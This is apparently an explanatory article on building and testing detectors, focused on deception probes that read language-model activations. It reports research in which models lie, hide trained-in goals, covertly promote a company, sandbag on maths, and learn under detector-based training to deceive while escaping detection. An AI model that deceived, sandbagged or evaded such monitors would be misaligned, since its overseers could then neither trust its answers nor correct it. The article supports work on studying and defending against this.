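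This has worked in practice. Voznyuk and Grabovoy removed the formatting differences before training, and their detectors' F1 score on collections without such differences rose from 0.33 to 0.65. A detector that gave every text the same answer would score 0.33 on an even mix of the two classes. For images, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) starts from real photographs and generates fakes to match them, so that the two classes have similar content and format. However, matching removes only the differences that somebody thought of. When Ricker and colleagues tested the resulting detector on their main set of images, light and moderate compression hardly affected it, but rotation did.

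Developers who can't change the data can reweight it, so that the rare items that contradict the shortcut count for more. In 1,000 of the emails from the example, the footer agrees with the label in 950 and disagrees in 50. If each of the 50 counts as much as 19 ordinary emails, the footer's weight again falls to zero. But the detector now depends heavily on those 50 emails. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 emails carry about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones. One wrong label among the 50 also does as much damage as 19 wrong labels among the ordinary emails.

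Reweighting also requires items that contradict the shortcut. In two of the collections of abstracts, every human text contained a double space, so there were no human texts without one to count more heavily. Fomin's prompts had a similar problem, because an entirely malicious collection has no harmless prompts to weigh against the others. He tried seven remedies, including several kinds of reweighting, and their effects on unseen collections ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Deleting 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the probe's performance either, so shortcuts may not fully explain its trouble with new sources.

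A later method, from *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), helped more. David and Fomin added a short instruction after each prompt, telling the language model to classify it, and had the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. Across nine unseen collections, this raised the average AUROC by 0.038, 0.032 and 0.006 for the three models tested. Asking the model to choose between "malicious" and "benign" worked about as well as using the meaningless labels "A" and "B", and David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

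Defenders can respond to an adversary by retraining the detector on the attacks. If half of the phishing emails in the new training data have a pasted-in footer, naive Bayes learns to flag any email with either sign of phishing, which is the same rule that lowering the cut-off would have produced. It then catches 80% of the disguised emails and 99% of the original kind, but false alarms rise from 5% to 24%. If attackers keep pasting in the footer and also move the payment details into an attachment that the detector doesn't read, it catches none of their emails.

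Real detectors show the same limit. Several of the image detectors that Ricker and colleagues tested did worse on WebP, another compressed format, than on JPEG, perhaps because their training hadn't included it. RADAR, a text detector trained against a program that paraphrases AI text, produced nearly the same results when Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped the abstracts. But it had caught only 23% to 33% of the AI abstracts before the change, so there were few correct verdicts to lose. Fomin also cites an experiment by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each target got past twelve recent defences against malicious prompts. Retraining is still worthwhile if it forces attackers to use methods that take more effort, but a test that repeats the attacks used in training can't show whether it has.

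### Machines compared with people who learn a list

The footer misleads the detector much as clean spelling misleads an employee trained to look for mistakes. In both cases, past examples alone don't show whether a sign comes from deception or from how the examples were gathered.

But people and machines tend to fail at different stages. Many employees never read the lesson, whereas a detector that scores 99% on its training collection has certainly learned something, but it's unclear what.

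Whoever writes a list of cues for staff can also leave out a silly one, such as double spaces. People are also less likely than detectors to learn such a cue by themselves, because they pay attention to what a picture shows or a text means. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to mark what looked artificial in AI-generated images and explain why. When people marked a person in the picture, they mostly pointed to the face or hands, and their explanations mentioned features such as anatomy, physics and unreadable writing. Maps of the areas that influenced several detectors matched these specific explanations poorly. The researchers infer that detectors combine many low-level features rather than relying on one recognisable fault, although the maps only approximate how a detector works.

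This makes a machine's cues harder for an attacker to read off, but the defender can't read them off either. An organization can tell its staff to stop trusting clean spelling. To correct a detector, someone first has to discover what it learned, then get new data or change the program.

A detector is much easier to test than an employee, however. An auditor can run it on 10,000 emails, each with and without a footer, without changing the detector. An employee who sees the same email twice will soon guess what is being tested.

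## Training deception detectors for AI models

A deception detector for a language model has to identify when the model says something it believes is false. The text alone may not be enough, because a model with a hidden goal can deny having one in exactly the same words as an honest model. Many researchers therefore look for lies in the model's internal activations, using probes like those in the last section.

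### How researchers train a probe

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). A simple probe takes the list from one layer, h₁, h₂ and so on, and computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. As with the detectors in the last section, what the probe learns depends on the examples.

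*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train a deception probe. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserts the same statement, for example about blue whales, as its answer in both cases. The probe is trained on the model's activations to tell which instruction preceded the statement. The researcher leaves out activations from the last five tokens of the answer so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. Researchers hope that the instruction puts the model into a deceptive state that the probe will detect elsewhere, but the probe could also learn to detect that the word "deceptive" appeared a few lines earlier.

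Most of the lies used to train deception detectors come from models that were told to lie, because chat models seldom lie without encouragement. Telling a model to lie produces labeled lies on demand, whereas someone has to find and judge each spontaneous lie. For *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,928 deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B to test a probe, and only 122 of them came without an instruction to deceive.

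### When the prompt gives the answer away

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested what such probes learn. They had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, assigned the character without telling the model how to answer. Each model answered every question once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, which produced 8,916 responses in all. A language model checked the responses, and a researcher then reviewed them by hand.

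In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so false answers always came after a character prompt and true ones after an assistant prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and false answers after the character prompt, so a probe could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart.

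Three further tests each set truth against something that usually goes with it:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees earlier questions answered wrongly under a rule that rewards false answers, which makes another false answer more likely than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Compliance.** The model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer breaks the formatting rule, "(13)", and the false one follows it, "[11]".

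The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" asked after an instructed answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
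| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes performed respectably when the prompt revealed the answer, but worse than chance when it didn't. Both had been trained on examples in which an instruction to be honest or dishonest matched the label. The fifth probe was trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so it couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart, and its performance barely dropped when the prompt no longer revealed the answer.

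All of the earlier probes in the table did badly on compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a partial explanation of the failures, because a true answer also disobeys the character prompt. It can't be the whole explanation, because the fifth probe had the lowest compliance score and still held up when both answers followed the same prompt. A rule about brackets may also be a poor substitute for an instruction to play a flat-earther.

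The new probe is no more complicated than the others. Its training examples are simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, presented in three formats: plain statements, negated statements, and yes-or-no questions that the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. In the third format, the false answer is the one that follows instructions, and the models assign it more than 99% of the probability shared between the two answers. Instruction-following and likelihood therefore match truth in the first two formats but not in the third, so a probe that relied on either would get a third of its training examples wrong.

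Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are not very surprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, because they designed the training data to separate these features from truth. The 0.976 is more impressive because the training data contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. Von Klinski and colleagues still expect to find more spurious features. On the newer model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three additional tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt, so it must have been responding to some other spurious feature.

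That failure could also mean that the probe is tracking the beliefs of the character the model is playing. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is round, the character is arguably lying, and a probe that flags the answer may be detecting that lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the model says as an ordinary assistant, since users get the same false information whichever character it comes from. That definition is sensible for protecting users, but a probe can fail their test and still be detecting a kind of lie.

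### Lies that nobody asked for

The collection from Llama 3.3 70B also shows that a good overall score can hide a failure on spontaneous lies. The AUROC for all deceptive answers was 0.98, but a detector that recognised every instructed lie and did no better than chance on the 122 spontaneous ones would also score about (2,806 × 1 + 122 × 0.5)/2,928 = 0.98.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same question. For instructed lies, the probability that the detector scored the lie higher was between 0.90 and 1.00, depending on the model and the detector's training data. For spontaneous lies, it was between 0.53 and 0.72. At the cut-off used, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model (two or three of 122).

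The spontaneous lies were also subtler. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer. In one pair, both answers admitted the same security failure in nearly the same words, and their scores differed by no more than 0.01. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. Researchers could test whether subtlety explains the result by instructing a model to tell equally mild lies and checking whether the probe misses those too.

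*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found a smaller gap in Llama 3.1 70B. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but didn't instruct it to.

| Probe trained on | AUROC on instructed lies | AUROC on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The 0.918 probably overstates the instructed probe's performance, because it is the best result from several combinations of where in the text to train the probe and where to apply it. Even so, training on spontaneous lies barely reduced performance on instructed ones, while training on instructed lies reduced performance on spontaneous ones more. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave weaker traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect the stronger traces of instructed lies.

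The average difference between deceptive and honest activations also had a similar direction in the two settings. The cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions. A value of 1 would mean identical directions, and chance would give about 0.01. Instructed lies therefore seem to partly resemble spontaneous ones, but they are an incomplete substitute.

### Several kinds of deception, several probes

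If lies differ this much, one detector may not work for all of them. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect the intention to deceive, but the figures can't establish that, because the two classes in training differ only in the instruction. The wording would have just as large an effect if the probes had learned to recognise instructions instead.

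The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers. The standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on a small validation set reached 0.721, and choosing the best type of probe for each collection raised the average to 0.797.

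Picking the best of 16 probes will produce a gain even if the types of deception are meaningless, so Natarajan and colleagues added two checks. First, they split each collection in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Second, they generated new lies of each type. The probe for that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in eight, compared with three expected by chance. Matching probes to types of deception seems to help, though less reliably than the gain of 0.108 suggests. It also requires knowing in advance what kind of lie to expect.

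Another approach keeps one probe but restricts its input. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on two harder tasks, detecting reports that concealed insider trading and detecting sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). They first split the activations into principal components, the directions in which the training examples varied most, and kept the top 100.

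A search using labelled examples from each new task found that 14 or 15 components, on average, were enough for good transfer. The components the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set. So the model's activations contained a signal that transferred, but ordinary training had weighted other components more heavily.

A developer usually won't have labelled examples of future lies, so Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to look at the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The language model described how the two groups differed and rated how well that difference would generalise. The probe used the 19 highest-rated components.

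| Components used | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labelled examples from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The method recovered 78% of the possible gain for insider trading without any examples of the new task, but only 25% for sandbagging. It resembles a trainer crossing silly cues off a list before teaching the rest. It depends on someone being able to describe what each component represents, and Yoo and Skapars tried it with only one model and one training collection.

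### Lies that training puts into a model

The most important lies to detect for safety may be those of a model that acquired a hidden goal in training and conceals it. Researchers imitate this with "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 of them to keep secrets. For instance, one assumes that the user is female and chooses French word endings accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The reasoning the models wrote before answering showed that they knew the truth.

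On instructed lies, the two probes and a detector based on the model's word probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained-in lies, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lying.

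Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much more encouraging results in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and tested them on seven of these model organisms and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that underperforms at maths.

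In much of the training data, a model first answers a question honestly or deceptively, then is asked a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the researchers supply both possible replies. "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and the truth after an honest one. This design is worth copying because, with equal numbers of all four combinations, neither the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label by itself, so the probe has to relate the two. The researchers also balanced conversation length, limited how many conversations came from any one source, and mixed in text by other models so that authorship wouldn't reveal the label. When they tested the probes on agents pursuing a hidden task, performance was still improving at 153,000 examples.

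The probes also transferred to lies that nobody had requested in the conversation. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. For all but the smallest model tested, every probe separated these false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The test used only answers that a judge had rated as extremely deceptive or fully truthful. Together with the results on mild spontaneous lies, this suggests that the probes' performance may depend more on how blatant a lie is than on whether someone asked for it.

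Two other details make the improvement look smaller. For the model organisms, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the written reasoning, which removed the doubtful cases. A simple comparison of the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial also gave a median AUROC of 0.913, as good as the probe's 0.908.

### How anyone knows that a model is lying

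All of these scores depend on labels, which in turn depend on claims about what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and identify three difficulties.

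A deceptive act may be a reflex rather than a strategy. A stick insect fools birds without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a response to the name. Distinguishing reflex from strategy requires checking whether the behaviour changes when the supposed victim's beliefs change.

A model that says false things in a test may also be playing along with the scenario. In one widely used test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks it about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who says false lines on stage isn't trying to fool the audience. If the model is likewise playing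 a role, a detector might be right not to flag its false statements.

The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even under questioning, though it readily dropped less plausible roles. If Gemini believed the prompt, its claim was false but not a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find each one useful but incomplete. Researchers can look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, as Cooney and colleagues and the *Telling FIBS* team later did, but they still have to establish what the model believes. They can take labels from the model's written reasoning, but then they test only the lies that the model spells out. They can train a belief into a model, but they have to check that the model actually holds it,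 and Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that seven existing families of model organisms held their intended beliefs. Studying agents at work helps because their actions can contradict their words, but real behaviour also has more innocent explanations. Finally, detectors trained on simple lies may work on strategic ones, but nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic lies.

Better data can't entirely remove a circularity in testing deception detectors. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says amounts to detecting a lie, so detectors can only be tested on lies that somebody can detect by some other method.

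*Telling FIBS* reports three weak results for the probe, including one on a model that underperforms at maths. The researchers argue that this model may not believe it has the goal of underperforming unless it has just acted on it. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, and this test could have contradicted it. But if researchers can explain every failure by saying that the model wasn't really lying, no result can count against the probe.

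Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar puzzle in a model they trained to secretly promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Perhaps the model has no such goal while it is serving free users. Even so, a pre-release audit that never triggers the promotional behavior will miss it.

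### Using the detector's verdicts to train the model

Developers train chat models partly on reviewers' judgements about which of two answers is better. A hurried reviewer may prefer a pleasing lie to an awkward truth, and the model learns to tell such lies. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a remedy in which a probe flags suspicious answers for a more careful, more expensive reviewer to examine.

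They simulated the reviewers with a reward R of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. The chance of preferring the lie was

e^R(lie) / (e^R(lie) + e^R(truth))

which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. If the detector caught a fixed share h of lies, the average reward for lying would be 2 − 3h, so honesty would pay whenever h exceeded one third. In the experiments, one third was nowhere near enough.

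The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which gave deceptive answers to about 22% of the test questions before this training. Three conditions led to mostly honest models:

- **An accurate detector.** When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive.
- **Learning from a fixed set of answers.** With a method called DPO, which doesn't have the model try out its own answers during training, the deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic hit rates. It was 15% with a detector that caught 82% of lies.
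- **A strong penalty for departing from an honest starting model.** With a detector that caught only about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

Under other conditions, training instead produced models that deceived in more than 85% of their answers while mostly escaping detection.

The 8% is a real improvement on 22%. The DPO results are closer to no change, but even that has some value when the simulated reviewers prefer undetected lies.

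The later scaling study repeated the scheme on models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. But bigger models also lied less before training, when the deception rate was around 80% for the smallest models in the study and below 20% for the largest. So the small models improved a great deal, while the largest may have improved only slightly, and the 14% figure comes from a single training run.

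Penalising every flagged answer without using the expensive reviewer worked about as well. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20% with or without the reviewer.

False alarms were a bigger obstacle. Detectors trained on a different collection of lies kept deception almost as low, but for Qwen models they flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. Detectors trained on other models' writing and applied to the model's own had a similar problem. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they flagged more than half of truthful answers when set to catch the highest shares of lies.

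These experiments also used only lies that contradict something in the prompt. The same study's probe flagged 2% of spontaneous lies from the 70-billion-parameter model, so it would do little to help a developer train such lies away.

### Choices for a developer

The easiest way to improve the training data is to add examples that break the usual links between truth and other features: honest answers that disobey the prompt, obedient answers that are false, and true and false answers to the same prompt. Spontaneous lies are harder to collect, but even a small number seem worth the effort. The honest examples should come from the model the detector will judge, doing the work it will do in use, because the false alarms in the scaling study came largely from a mismatch between the honest examples in training and those in use.

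To test a detector, a developer can hold out whole categories from training, such as one motive for lying, one set of characters or one kind of task. The developer can also report results for spontaneous lies separately, so that an overall average doesn't obscure them. The audit procedure from the last section also applies here.

A detector's cut-off needs its own held-out data. One well-known probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set its cut-off, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. At those rates, if 10 answers in 10,000 are lies, the probe will catch about seven and raise about 100 false alarms. Confirming a lower false-alarm rate takes many honest answers. If a probe raises no false alarms on n honest answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate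 above 0.1% takes around 3,000 honest answers with no false alarms.

Anyone who uses a detector's output to train a model should keep at least one other detector out of training, as Cundy and Gleave recommend, to check whether the model has adapted to the first. The reserved detector should learn from different data and preferably work differently, for example by reading the model's written reasoning or comparing its claims with what it did. Developers also shouldn't use it for smaller decisions. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the reserved detector, that detector has become part of the training, and the developer needs another one to check the result.
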